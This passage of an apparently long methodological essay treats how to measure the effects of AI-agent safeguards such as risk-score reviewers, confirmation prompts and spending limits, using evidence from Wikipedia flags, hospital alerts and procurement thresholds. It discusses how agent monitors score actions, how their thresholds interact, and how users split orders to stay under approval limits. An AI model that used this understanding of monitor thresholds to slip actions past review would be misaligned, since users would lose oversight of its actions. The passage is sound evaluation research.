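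These are large jumps, but they do not show that Wikipedia caught more damage overall. Moderators have limited time, and they may have checked more flagged edits partly by giving less attention to edits that scored just below the threshold. As with the coding agent's prompts, they may also have assumed that edits without a flag were safe. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare moderation before and after the system arrived, but reverts varied too much over time for them to measure the change.

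The flags affected some people's edits much more than others. Just below the middle cutoff, moderators reverted 33.5 percent of edits by people without an account and 15.5 percent of edits by registered users. Just above it, they reverted 50.2 and 44.5 percent. Without a flag, moderators seem to have relied heavily on who wrote an edit, and the flag made them look at edits they would otherwise have trusted. A confirmation prompt might likewise make a user check an agent's purchase from a familiar shop. But the pattern did not hold when registered users were compared by another sign of trustworthiness, having a profile page. At the lowest cutoff, the flag raised reverts from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for users without a page and only from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for users with one.

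TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked at contested reverts, which a third editor later undid. Among reverted edits by people without an account, the contested share fell from 3.08 percent just below the middle cutoff to 2.81 percent just above it. They take this as evidence that flags help moderators decide more accurately. But the flag also changes which edits moderators revert, so the reverts on the two sides of the cutoff are not alike. A log that leaves out declined purchases causes the same problem. Contested reverts per 100 edits rose from about 1.0 to about 1.4, because moderators reverted many more edits. A company that checks only the share of denials that users overrule could miss a similar rise in mistaken denials.

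A Wikipedia moderator is more like an agent's user than a Facebook commenter is, because the moderator and the user both review something they did not write. Moderators see the colour of the flag, and the people who write the edits have little control over the score. The outcome measures only how moderators treat the flagged edit, so it can't show whether they are more or less careful with the next one, which is where risk compensation would appear.

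Moderators also look for damage and choose to turn the tool on, whereas a confirmation prompt interrupts someone who wants to finish a task. This may be one reason flags changed so many decisions on Wikipedia while most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

### Alerts for hospital patients who may get worse

Neither moderation study measures physical or financial harm. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to doing so. It covers four general medical units at Stanford Hospital that began using an automated alert one after another during 2021. Every 15 minutes, software combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reaches 65, an alert prompts the patient's nurse and doctor to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive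 steps.

Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 patients stayed in units that were using the alert. The running variable was each patient's highest score during the stay, excluding scores after an emergency. Of these patients, 963 came within 7 points of the cutoff. The main outcome was whether a patient needed the hospital's rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiopulmonary arrest. The alert reduced the share of patients with such an event by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1).

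That estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. The software selected 6.09 points, which gives a reduction of 11.9, but Gallo and colleagues thought an outlier had distorted the selection, so they used 7. They found a reduction at every bandwidth from 1 to 15, but above 9 the confidence intervals include zero. Wider bandwidths normally give narrower intervals, so the estimate itself must have moved towards zero, perhaps because the true curve bends.

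When Gallo and colleagues added deaths in hospital to the outcome, the reduction was 7.0 points, with an interval from a 16.6-point reduction to a 2.6-point increase. A bandwidth below 5 would have produced a significant result for this combined outcome. For deaths alone, the estimated reduction was 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase, so it is unclear from this study whether the alert saved lives.

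The main outcome consists mostly of staff decisions. If a nurse and a doctor are already discussing a patient because of the alert, they may see no need to call the rapid response team, and the count falls even if the patient is just as ill. Transfers to intensive care fell by 7.5 points and the other two events together by 4.1, but both intervals include zero. Interruptions would be a poor measure of danger in an agent study because they are also decisions, which can change when the danger does not.

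For the placebo test, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without alerting anyone. Among 1,731 patients near the cutoff, the estimate was a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1. The interval excludes a drop of 10 points, so something about a score of 65 itself is unlikely to explain the main result.

The study drew a letter from Goulden, *Clinical Evaluations of Early Warning Scores* (2024), and a reply from Gallo and two colleagues. According to *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the exchange was about the choice of bandwidth and how long after first crossing the cutoff patients reached their highest score. The timing matters because a score recorded after an alert may reflect care prompted by the alert. In the original article, Gallo and colleagues acknowledged that this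 could bias the estimate. They reported little or no delay between the first crossing and the highest score for patients near the cutoff, and no bunching at 65. They expected any bias to make the alert look less effective than it was.

Other research on hospital alerts does not settle the question. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients to such a system, and that trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a one-year trial without randomisation, in which 2,906 patients triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06 percent of that group (roughly 15 arrests) and 2.07 percent of the rest (roughly 31).

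However, all of those patients had crossed the cutoff, and the groups differ in how staff responded. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff responded, would presumably be counted in the group without a response. Comparing users who read a prompt with users who dismissed it without reading it would have a similar flaw.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a stronger test, a stepped-wedge trial across several hospitals in which groups of patients start to receive the system at different times, in random order. It has no results yet. Unlike a comparison at 65, such a trial can measure a safeguard's effect on all patients, including those who never reach the cutoff.

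The hospital alert works like a confirmation prompt, since it interrupts a person and leaves the decision to them. Nurses and doctors could learn that alerts begin at 65, but they would have trouble manipulating a score built from 31 measures. They are also trained professionals following a checklist, so their response may be a poor guide to how someone reacts when a shopping agent asks about a coat. Their decisions affect the patient, whereas an agent's user is often the one harmed by a mistake. The closest parallel is the repeated scoring in the data. The hospital software scores the same patient every 15 minutes, and a coding agent's reviewer may score dozens of actions in one session, and each response can change what comes next.

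## What goes wrong when an agent is scored many times in one session?

If an outcome belongs to a coding agent's whole session, such as whether the user later undoes the agent's work, the analyst has to reduce the session's risk scores to one running variable. The highest score seems a natural choice. If the agent asks for confirmation at 80, the user saw a prompt exactly when the session's highest score was 80 or more. The Stanford study of hospital alerts likewise used each patient's highest score.

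A prompt or denial can change the scores that follow it. This is called treatment feedback. For example, an agent may switch to a safer action after a denial, and that action should get a lower score. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a November 2026 preprint by Subir Hait, works out what a comparison of highest scores estimates when this happens.

### Two scores and their maximum

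Hait's model covers patients whom a hospital assesses twice. Set the cutoff at zero. Let *X* be the first score and *Z* the second score the patient would get if no alert had come before it. An early alert lowers the second score by *K*, or raises it if *K* is negative. The recorded second score *S* and the highest score *M* are then

$$S=Z-K\cdot 1\{X\ge 0\},\qquad M=\max(X,S)$$

The term 1{*X* ≥ 0} equals 1 if the first score reached the cutoff and 0 otherwise. *M* is zero or more exactly when at least one assessment triggered an alert, so no patient is placed on the wrong side of the cutoff. The model also assumes that an alert has the same effect τ whether it comes early or late. The comparison can still give the wrong answer, because feedback changes which patients have a highest score near the cutoff.

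The preprint does not discuss coding agents, so the following example is invented, but it keeps the proportions of one of Hait's. Suppose each session has two reviewed actions. Without prompts, their scores would be independent and uniformly distributed from 70 to 90. Users undo the work in 40 percent of unprompted sessions whose second action scores 80, and the rate rises by 2 percentage points for each point of that score, because riskier tasks produce higher scores. A prompt at 80 cuts the rate by 4 percentage points. A prompt on the first action also lowers the second action's score by 5 points.

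A session's highest score can fall just below 80 in two ways. In half of these sessions, the first action scores just below 80 and the second scores lower, averaging 75, so users undo 30 percent of them. In the other half, the second action scores just below 80 and the first scores lower, and users undo 40 percent. Across both halves, users undo 35 percent.

The group just above 80 includes some risky sessions that have no counterpart just below it. If the first action scores 80 and the second would have scored 84, the prompt brings the second down to 79. The highest score is then 80, so the session counts as borderline. If the first action scores 79 and the second 84, the highest score is 84, and the session is not close to the cutoff.

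For every 100 sessions just below the cutoff, there are 125 just above it. The 25 extra sessions would have had second scores between 80 and 85, and without a prompt, users would have undone 45 percent of them. That raises the unprompted rate in the upper group from 35 to 37 percent. The prompt lowers it to 33 percent, so the estimated effect is −2 points instead of −4.

### The bias formula

When feedback moves scores in only one direction, Hait shows that the bias is

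$$\Delta_M-\tau=\frac{J}{f_+}\,\big(m_K-\mu_0\big)$$

The outcome jumps by Δ*_M* at the cutoff when the highest score is the running variable. The density of cases just above the cutoff is *f*₊, which is *J* higher than the density just below. The average outcome just below the cutoff is μ₀. Without treatment, the cases added by feedback would have had an average outcome of *m_K*.

The formula holds because extra cases make up a share *J*/*f*₊ of the upper group and, without treatment, the rest would have had the same average outcome as the lower group. In the example, the share is 25/125, or 0.2, and the extra sessions are 45 − 35 = 10 points worse, so the bias is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

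If a prompt raises the next score instead, feedback removes cases from just above the cutoff and *J* is negative. In the same example, raising the second score by 2.5 points makes the effect look slightly too large, at −4.36. Raising it by 5 gives exactly the true effect, −4, because the missing sessions happen to have the same average outcome as those just below the cutoff. The density still jumps, so the estimate can be correct even when the density test fails.

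With feedback in only one direction, a continuous density rules out this bias. But a density test that finds no significant jump may have too little data. To bound the bias, Hait recommends calculating a confidence interval for the relative jump and multiplying its largest absolute value by the largest plausible difference in outcomes. If the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28 and the analyst believes the extra sessions are at most 10 points better or worse, the bias is at most 2.8 points. Without that belief, the limit for a yes-or-no outcome is 28 points, which is too large to be useful.

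### A fall that looks like a rise

A continuous density offers no such protection if prompts lower some later scores and raise others. Suppose the first prompt lowers the second score by 10 points in half of the sessions and raises it by 10 in the other half. Among sessions whose first action scores just above 80, all those with a lowered second score have their highest score just above 80, however risky the second action would have been. In the rest, the second action scores between 80 and 100, which moves the highest score away from the cutoff in almost all of them.

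Feedback adds as many sessions as it removes, so the density does not jump. But the added sessions are much riskier than the removed ones, as the table shows.

| Highest score | Which action had it | Sessions | Undone without a prompt | Undone in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 80 | First | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| Just below 80 | Second | 50 | 40% | 40% |
| Just below 80 | Either | 100 | 35% | 35% |
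| Just above 80 | First | 50 | 40% | 36% |
| Just above 80 | Second | 50 | 40% | 36% |
| Just above 80 | Either | 100 | 40% | 36% |

The prompt reduces undone work by 4 points in every session where it appears, but the estimated effect is a 1-point rise. These figures come from Hait's example, where the outcome is a patient's risk. With the same 5-point bias, a prompt with no effect would appear to cause a 5-point rise.

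Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a biased estimate. In Hait's simulations of this case, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true effect in 81.5 percent of data sets with 20,000 patients and in 32.5 percent of those with 200,000. Neither a narrower bandwidth nor machine-learning adjustment for other patient characteristics removes the bias. It disappears only as the correlation between the two scores becomes almost perfect.

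When feedback moves cases in both directions, the analyst has to assume a limit on the total number moved, because the analyst cannot estimate it from the highest scores. In this example, even the correct limit leaves a range from −9 to +11 points.

Hait argues that scores from AI models are especially exposed to two-way feedback because the models read medical records, and an alert leads staff to order tests and take measurements that go into those records. Hait has not shown that this feedback occurs in any hospital. A coding agent's reviewer is in a similar position because it reads the session transcript. The Codex reviewer's instructions were to rate an action as less risky if the user had explicitly asked for it, so approving one prompt might lower later scores even if the later actions were just as dangerous. An earlier denial in the transcript might instead make the reviewer stricter.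 No one appears to have measured either effect.

Ignoring all scores after the first prompt can increase the bias. Every session with a first action just above 80 then stays near the cutoff, while a session with a first action just below 80 stays only if its second score is also low. In the example with 5-point feedback, ignoring the later scores changes the estimate from −2 to +1, and the estimate would be +1 even if prompts had no effect on later scores. The same bias arises if users close the session after a prompt, because there are then no later scores.

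### Choosing a score that the prompt cannot change

The simplest remedy is to use each session's first score as the running variable, because no earlier prompt in the session can have affected it. Some sessions with a first score just below 80 will still trigger a prompt later, so the design is fuzzy. In the invented example, half of these sessions do. Users undo 38 percent of sessions just below the cutoff and 36 percent of those just above it. Dividing this 2-point drop by the 50-point rise in the chance of a prompt gives the correct effect of −4 points.

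The estimate assumes that early and late prompts have the same effect, which is doubtful for agents. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early, and a late prompt may also come after the agent has done most of the work. If the effects differ, the estimate mixes the effect of a prompt with the effect of its timing.

Long sessions also weaken the first score's effect on whether a session ever has a prompt. Suppose every later action has an independent 5 percent chance of triggering one. After 20 more actions, 64 percent of the sessions that started just below 80 have had a prompt anyway. After 60 more, 95 percent have, so the first score changes the chance of ever seeing a prompt by only 5 points, and the relevance assumption fails in practice. Most sessions are unusable regardless of length, because their first action is routine and scores far from 80.

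Using each user's first action near the cutoff also avoids the bias from using the highest score, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Facebook comments. It keeps more data than using the first score, because an action that scores 78 can count even if it comes thirty actions into the session. The estimate still includes the effects of any later prompts.

Hait suggests reporting an estimate based on an early score alongside one based on the highest score. A large difference between the two may indicate feedback, but it could also arise because early and late alerts have different effects. Close agreement does not rule out feedback, since some kinds of feedback cause little bias.

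### Separating one prompt from the next

Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein (2010) faced a related problem in *The Value of School Facility Investments*, a study of California school districts, where voters decide whether a district may borrow money for buildings. A district that narrowly loses a vote often holds another and wins it. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers several years later understates the effect of borrowing, because many of the losers have borrowed by then.

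An agent scored many times in one session faces the cutoff repeatedly, which makes the design dynamic. Cellini and colleagues distinguish two effects of a district winning a vote to borrow. The total effect includes any change in later borrowing, while the direct effect is what winning would do if the district never borrowed again. They estimate the total effect first and then remove the part that comes from later votes.

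In an invented version for agents, divide each user's activity into blocks of ten actions, starting with a borderline one. A prompt on that action raises inspection by 6 percentage points in the first block, and the total effect in the second block is 3 points. The prompt also makes the agent propose safer actions, so the chance of a prompt at the start of the second block is 20 points lower. The direct effect in the second block is then

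$$3-(-0.20\times 6)=4.2\ \text{percentage points}$$

Without the correction, the analyst would conclude that the effect of a prompt fades faster than it does. The correction assumes that every prompt has the same effect, whatever came before it. Hsu and Shen (2024), in *Dynamic regression discontinuity under treatment effect heterogeneity*, show that when effects vary, the correction is valid only if repeated treatments have the same average effect as the first, and whether someone gets a later treatment is unrelated to how much it would affect them. If a second treatment works less well than the first, as it would with prompt fatigue, the correction underestimates the direct effect.

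Hsu and Shen propose a method that lets a treatment's effect depend on whether the previous treatment took place. It also allows people to choose whether to face the cutoff again, as a user does by continuing a session. The method assumes that, among people whose first score was near the cutoff and who face it again, the second score is unrelated to the outcome they would have without a second treatment. That is hard to accept if the outcome is harm, because a reviewer's risk score is supposed to predict harm. It is more plausible if the outcome is how often users inspect the agent's work, especially if the analyst compares users who inspected equally often before. With more than two rounds, the method also assumes that effects depend on the most recent treatment but not on older ones.

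Ruggieri (2023), in *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity*, drops the assumption about second scores and instead assumes that groups with different later treatments would otherwise have followed parallel trends. An analyst can partly check this in earlier data. The method also assumes that people do not react to a treatment before it happens. Users who relax because they expect the agent to ask for confirmation soon would violate this assumption.

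A company that only wants to know whether to lower the cutoff slightly may not need to separate the prompts. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) estimates the long-run change in outcomes for each additional treatment that a slightly lower cutoff would cause. For every score near the cutoff, the method adds up the person's later outcomes and, separately, their later treatments, usually giving less weight to the distant future. It then estimates how much each sum jumps at the cutoff and divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in treatments.

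In one simulation, the immediate effect was 1 and the long-run effect was about 3. An ordinary regression discontinuity that pooled all the scores estimated the immediate effect correctly, but clustering by user would not turn that estimate into the long-run effect. Using only each person's first score and adding up all later outcomes gave intervals roughly three times as wide as the new method's.

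Ghosh and Wager make fewer assumptions about how treatment effects vary than Cellini and colleagues or Hsu and Shen do. But they assume that, given everything that happened before, the score has a continuous distribution near the cutoff, and whole-number risk scores don't meet this condition. Their method also needs complete records, because an unlogged prompt is missing from the sum of later treatments.

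### Budgets and counts

A running total makes the same problem worse, because earlier treatment affects the total directly. Suppose a shopping agent must ask before any purchase that would take the month's spending above $500. On 20 March, two customers have each spent $470. One orders a $25 lamp, which brings the total to $495 without a prompt. The other orders a $35 lamp, approves the purchase when prompted, and reaches $505.

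By the end of March, the first customer has approved two more purchases and spent $610. The prompt made the second customer more careful, so they have bought nothing else and are still at $505. An analyst who uses end-of-month totals would keep the second customer and exclude the first as too far from the limit. Customers who finish at $495 are often people who had little left to buy, or who came close to the limit on the last day of the month.

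Classifying customers by their final total can also put them on the wrong side of the threshold. If the second customer had declined the $35 lamp and bought nothing else, the total would have stayed at $470, even though the agent had asked for confirmation. A session's highest risk score doesn't have this problem if the log keeps the scores of declined actions.

The analyst should instead use the attempted total, which is spending so far plus the price of the purchase being considered. Each customer's first purchase with an attempted total near $500 can then serve as the borderline case, which correctly puts the two lamps on opposite sides of the limit. But spending rises with every purchase unless the customer returns something, so a customer at $495 can buy almost nothing more without a prompt. If 90 percent of such customers buy something else that month, crossing the limit raises the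 chance of seeing a prompt that month only from 90 to 100 percent.

For this reason, a monthly budget is better for studying what happens before the next purchase, such as whether the customer checks the receipt for the lamp, and gives poor evidence about regret over the whole month. How long a customer faces prompts also depends on the date. A customer who reaches $500 on 5 March may face prompts for almost four weeks, while one who reaches it on 30 March faces them for a day or two. The analyst can estimate the effect separately for early and late dates, because the date of the borderline purchase is fixed before the prompt appears.

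Counts of denials depend even more on how long a session lasts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks, so a session with only 15 reviewed actions can't reach the threshold. Suppose that after each block, one session in five ends without another block. Of 1,000 sessions that reach 19 blocks, 200 end with 19 and 800 reach 20. If the reviewer blocks nothing more once a person is approving each action, all 800 finish with exactly 20, including those that would otherwise have reached 25 or 40. The rule therefore causes sessions to cluster at 20, and comparing final counts of 19 and 20 compares sessions that stopped with sessions that kept going.

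The earlier blocks are also treatments. After 19 blocks, an agent may have changed its approach several times, and the user may have stepped in. A comparison at 20 blocks could show at most what manual approval adds after that history.

Anthropic could make a better comparison if it kept the reviewer's underlying probability for each action. Among sessions with 19 blocks so far, it could compare those whose next action the reviewer narrowly blocked with those whose next action it narrowly allowed. The difference in outcomes would combine the effect of one more block with the effect of switching to manual approval. The same comparison among sessions with 18 blocks would give the effect of a block alone, and subtracting it would leave the effect of the switch. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a similar method, difference-in-discontinuities, for two time periods. The subtraction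 works only if the nineteenth and twentieth blocks have the same effect apart from the switch. Very few sessions are likely to reach that many blocks.

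## Do users keep their actions just under the threshold?

Approval limits for agents are very new, and no published data appear to show how purchases cluster around them. Evidence from similar thresholds is mixed. Czech officials set the estimated value of hundreds of public contracts just below the limit for a simpler procedure, while Swiss shoppers did not keep their card payments below the amount that required a PIN. Answering an agent's approval prompt, like entering a PIN, may take only a few seconds. But a user can often change an order before the agent places it, much as an official can change an estimate.

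### Notches and kinks

A confirmation prompt takes a little of the user's time, and approving a $101 order takes about as long as approving a $900 one. Economists call a fixed cost for crossing a line a notch. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes notches in tax systems, where a small change in behaviour makes the tax bill jump. At a kink, the cost starts from zero at the line and grows with the distance past it. If a shop charged a 5 percent fee on whatever part of an order exceeded $100, the fee would be 5 cents on a $101 order and $5 on a $200 one. For a purchase of *x* dollars and a limit of *c*, the extra costs are

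$$\text{notch: } \varphi\cdot 1\{x>c\},\qquad \text{kink: } t\cdot\max(0,\,x-c)$$

Here φ is what the user would pay to avoid the interruption, and *t* is the rate of the fee.

Both can cause bunching. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Taxpayers also bunched at the income where tax first becomes due, but not at any other kink.

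A notch should also leave a shortage of cases just above the limit, with numbers returning to normal farther up. Suppose a user would pay $2 to avoid a prompt. If a $104 coat is worth only $1 more to them than a $98 coat, after subtracting the price difference, they will buy the cheaper one. If a $112 coat is worth $5 more, they will buy it and approve the prompt. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, found both an excess below tax notches in Pakistan and a shortage above them.

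Just above such a notch, some taxpayers could earn less and still have more money left after tax, yet most taxpayers in these ranges did not respond. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, meaning obstacles such as not knowing about the rule or being unable to adjust one's income. They use the number of people who stay to estimate how strong the response would be without frictions. That step is doubtful for confirmation prompts, since a user who pays $104 gets a different coat from one who pays $98, and some users set a limit because they want the agent to ask.

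### Measuring the excess

To measure bunching, the analyst needs a counterfactual distribution, which is how many purchases there would be at each price if the agent had no limit. The usual method sorts purchases into narrow price bins and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the limit. The curve then predicts the counts in those bins:

$$C_j=\sum_{i=0}^{q}\beta_i Z_j^{\,i}+\sum_{k\in R}\gamma_k\,1\{j=k\}+\varepsilon_j$$

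*C_j* is the number of purchases in bin *j*, *Z_j* is the bin's distance from the limit, *q* is the degree of the curve, and *R* is the set of bins left out. Each γ*_k* is the difference between the actual and predicted counts in one of those bins. The excess is the sum of these differences below the limit, and the shortfall is the sum above it with the sign reversed.

In an invented example with a $100 limit, the curve predicts 400 purchases in every $5 bin.

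| Purchase total | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95.01 to $100 | 400 | 700 | +300 |
| $100.01 to $105 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| $105.01 to $110 | 400 | 320 | −80 |
| $110.01 to $115 | 400 | 360 | −40 |

The excess is 300 and the shortfall is 220. To estimate the expected count, the analyst has to leave out the three bins above the limit as well as the one below it, because avoidance has reduced the counts above the limit. An analyst who used the average of those three bins would expect about 327 purchases and report an excess of 373.

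If users had only moved purchases from just above the limit to just below it, the excess and the shortfall would be equal. The difference of 80 between them depends heavily on the curve. If the true expected number were 420 per bin rather than 400, the excess and the shortfall would both be 280. Even if 400 is exactly right, chance variation in the 1,680 purchases gives the difference a standard error of about 41, so 80 is barely distinguishable from zero. Repeat purchases by the same users would make the standard error larger.

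### Where 80 extra purchases could come from

If more data confirm the difference, it may be because many goods are priced at $99 or $99.99, or because users split larger orders. If users split 40 orders of $196 into pairs of $98 orders, the bin below $100 would gain 80 purchases. The table would not show the 40 orders missing near $200 because its range ends below that.

The analyst can separate the two explanations by looking at users with a $50 limit. Their agents ask for confirmation at both $99 and $101, so these users gain nothing by keeping a purchase under $100. Suppose that, after scaling for the number of users, they make 480 purchases in the bin below $100 and 400 in each of the others. Prices ending in 99 would then account for all 80 extra purchases. If they make 400 in every bin, the prices explain none of the extra purchases, and splitting becomes more likely. If they make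 440 in the bin below $100, the prices explain 40 of the extra purchases, and 20 split orders could explain the other 40. Users with different limits may buy different things, so the comparison works best within the same shops and kinds of goods.

An analyst can also identify split orders directly by linking purchases in the log by user, seller and time. Auditors of government purchase cards do this. FEDweek reports that an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought 16 more from the same seller at the same price 22 minutes later. Another divided an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes. *Splitting Purchases* (2025), from the Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General, lists two or more similar purchases from one supplier, each just under an approval limit, as a warning sign.

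Some linked purchases are innocent, since people forget things and order again. To estimate how common this is, the analyst can count how often users with a $50 limit place two orders of $95 to $100 with the same seller within an hour. Only a higher rate among users with a $100 limit suggests splitting.

The 80 is also a net figure. If users abandoned 30 of the 220 missing purchases or made them without the agent, only 190 moved to just below the limit, and price endings and split orders would have to account for 110 purchases instead of 80.

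### Buying less or splitting the order

The ways a user can avoid the prompt differ greatly in how much money they put at risk. The table gives invented cases for a $100 limit.

| What the user does | Planned order | What the agent buys without asking | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a cheaper coat | $104 | $98 | Falls by $6 |
| Leaves out an item for good | $130 | $95 | Falls by $35 |
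| Orders the item a week later | $130 | $95, then $35 | Unchanged |
| Splits the order | $196 | $98 twice | Unchanged |
| Buys the coat without the agent | $104 | Nothing | Unchanged |

Splitting a purchase to stay under the limit avoids the review that the limit was meant to ensure, and the user could still lose just as much if the purchase is bad. Buying less reduces that possible loss but also avoids review, so its effect on safety is mixed. If the 220 missing purchases moved from their original bins to the one below $100, users would spend about $1,900 less in total, but they would no longer review about $21,000 of purchases that would otherwise have triggered a prompt.

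Tax researchers similarly distinguish between earning less and reporting less. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can explain the bunching among the self-employed. *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis that covers corporate taxes in Pakistan, studies a kink at which firms had little to gain from changing their actual business. Many firms bunched there anyway, which suggests misreporting.

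An analyst of agent purchases can use the same idea by looking at orders that are unlikely to be part of a split because the user bought nothing else from that seller, and no similar item elsewhere, for a month before and after. Any excess of these isolated purchases just below $100, beyond what price endings explain, suggests that users bought less. The agent's log may contain better evidence, since it may record the user's instructions. "Keep it under $100" and "order these separately so you don't have to ask me" lead to similar receipts, but the first is a request to limit spending and the second is a request to split the order.

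### Limits chosen to fit the shopping

Purchases can bunch just below a limit because customers chose limits that fit their usual shopping, even if nobody changed a purchase to stay under one. Suppose one customer mostly buys school clothes for $80 to $100 and sets a $100 limit so that the agent can handle those purchases alone. Another regularly orders $180 of groceries and sets a $200 limit. When the analyst measures every purchase as a distance from the customer's own limit, purchases are common just below zero and rare just above it.

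A product that lets users set any limit would make this worse. A user whose regular pet-food order costs $118 might set the limit at $120. The order would then fall just below the limit every month, as if the user were deliberately avoiding it.

The analyst can check what the same customers bought before they set a limit. If their orders were already concentrated between $80 and $100, the pattern is mostly selection. If orders just above $100 became rarer afterwards while those just below became more common, avoidance is more likely. But people may set a limit because they expect their shopping to change, so this check is imperfect. Studying customers who keep the company's default limit avoids this problem, but some of them may not know they have a limit.

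### Why people need to see the number

To stay just under a threshold, a user must know where it is, know which side an action will fall on before taking it, and be able to change the action. Users can usually do all three when the threshold is a dollar limit.

Not everyone remembers a spending limit. In *Tap or Cap?*, a survey by the market-research firm Attest, 64 percent of consumers knew that British contactless card payments had a £100 limit. People who picked their own limit would probably remember it more often.

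Users who can't see the risk score can't aim for a value just under the threshold. They might learn that some kinds of requests lead to prompts and avoid those requests, but this would reduce the number of actions across a wide range of scores instead of creating a pile at 79. The Facebook comment scores and the Stanford hospital scores, which people could not easily see and adjust, showed no bunching at their cutoffs.

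The 80-point rule in Codex was a partial exception, because users saw the scores. After a denial at 83, a user could ask for the action explicitly, which might lower the next score. But the user would not know the new score in advance, so landing just under the threshold would be hard. Bunching is therefore more likely at a dollar limit than at a risk-score threshold, and finding none in risk scores is only weak evidence that there is none in purchases.

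### Public contracts and government cards

The clearest numbers come from Czech public procurement. A July 2006 reform let public bodies invite at least five firms of their choice, instead of holding an open competition, if a contract's anticipated value was below a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million Czech crowns, about $1 million. Officials set the anticipated value themselves, and firms could bid above it, so an official could lower the figure without changing the work.

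Palguta and Pertold (2017) counted contracts in bins of 250,000 crowns and compared the three bins below each threshold with a fitted curve. They also compared the last bin below the threshold before and after the reform.

| Type of contract | Contracts studied | Excess below the threshold | Excess relative to the expected count in one bin | Rise in the last bin after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
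| Construction | 8,830 | 581 | 9.4 times | 156% |
| Goods | 5,228 | 282 | 2.0 times | 113% |
| Services | 6,357 | 501 | 3.0 times | 182% |

The comparison over time matters because officials like round numbers, and contracts already clustered at about every million crowns before the reform. Palguta and Pertold prefer the estimates that account for this, which are smaller but still large. The excess across all three types is 1,364 contracts, or 11 percent of all contracts awarded under the simpler procedure.

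The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to a firm with hidden owners. The officials who avoided the threshold therefore differed from the others, or used their freedom differently, which would bias a comparison of outcomes above and below it.

Construction and services may show more bunching because their value is harder to check than the price of goods. Similarly, purchases made through agents might show more bunching for a holiday with many optional extras than for a book with one listed price.

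Avoidance also varies among decision-makers. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial bunching in Italian public works under appointed officials but none under elected ones. *Bunching Below Thresholds to Manipulate Public Procurement* (Tas, 2023) examined more than two million contracts in the European Union and found a high probability of bunching at 10 to 13 percent of authorities. A company that pools data from all its users could miss a small group who often avoid confirmation prompts.

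Purchase cards are closer to a shopping agent because each transaction is small. *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2018) counts it as a split purchase when a cardholder divides a requirement above the limit into two or more purchases to get around it. *Old tricks for abusing purchase cards apparently still in use, audit finds* (Nextgov, 2011) reports that an audit of cards at the US tax agency, which had a $3,000 limit, identified 843 potential split purchases. These involved 437 cardholders and 3,066 transactions, an average of about 3.6 transactions per potential split purchase.

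At a VA hospital in Charleston with the same limit, auditors found that 40 of 139 sampled purchases were unauthorized, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds*. The audit followed a tip, so the share is probably higher than at a typical hospital.

These audits show that people split purchases to avoid approval, but not how common this is, because auditors look for suspicious cases and do not estimate how many similar pairs of purchases would occur without a limit. Government employees also have a stronger reason to split than most agent users, since a purchase above their limit can require competitive bidding, which takes far longer than tapping "approve".

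### Card payments that need a PIN

Contactless card payments above a set amount require a PIN, which is probably the closest everyday equivalent to a confirmation prompt. Switzerland raised that amount from 40 to 80 francs in April 2020. In *Consumer Adoption and Use of Payment Technology*, Brown, Felber and Meyer (2025) studied more than 20 million debit-card payments made with 406,550 cards between 2019 and 2021. They found no bunching at 40 or 80 francs, before or after the change.

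The result comes from a plot of payment amounts, so a small excess could have gone unnoticed, though a large one, such as the 75 percent excess in the invented example, would surely have been visible. The result also covers only cards used at the same shops in all four of the study's periods, and 97 percent of the payments were in retail stores.

Shoppers did change how they paid. The share of payments made by tapping the card rose by 24 percentage points for amounts between 40 and 80 francs, compared with 16 points below that range and 18 points above it. Brown and colleagues estimate that the higher limit itself added about 5 to 8 points. But people apparently didn't care enough about convenience to change what they bought. Users of a shopping agent might likewise buy the same things but make the larger purchases themselves, which would leave a shortfall of agent purchases above the limit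 and no excess below it.

Shoppers at a checkout have already filled their baskets, and putting an item back takes longer than typing a four-digit code. Changing an agent's order may take only a few words, so the Swiss result probably understates how much bunching to expect with agents. But users who delegate shopping to save effort may not bother to keep the total under the threshold.

The average contactless payment in Britain rose from £11.86 in September 2021 to £15.30 in December, after the limit increased to £100 on 15 October, according to FF News. Larger payments that once needed a PIN now counted as contactless, which would raise the average even if nobody changed what they bought. The rise therefore doesn't show that people had been keeping their payments under the old limit.

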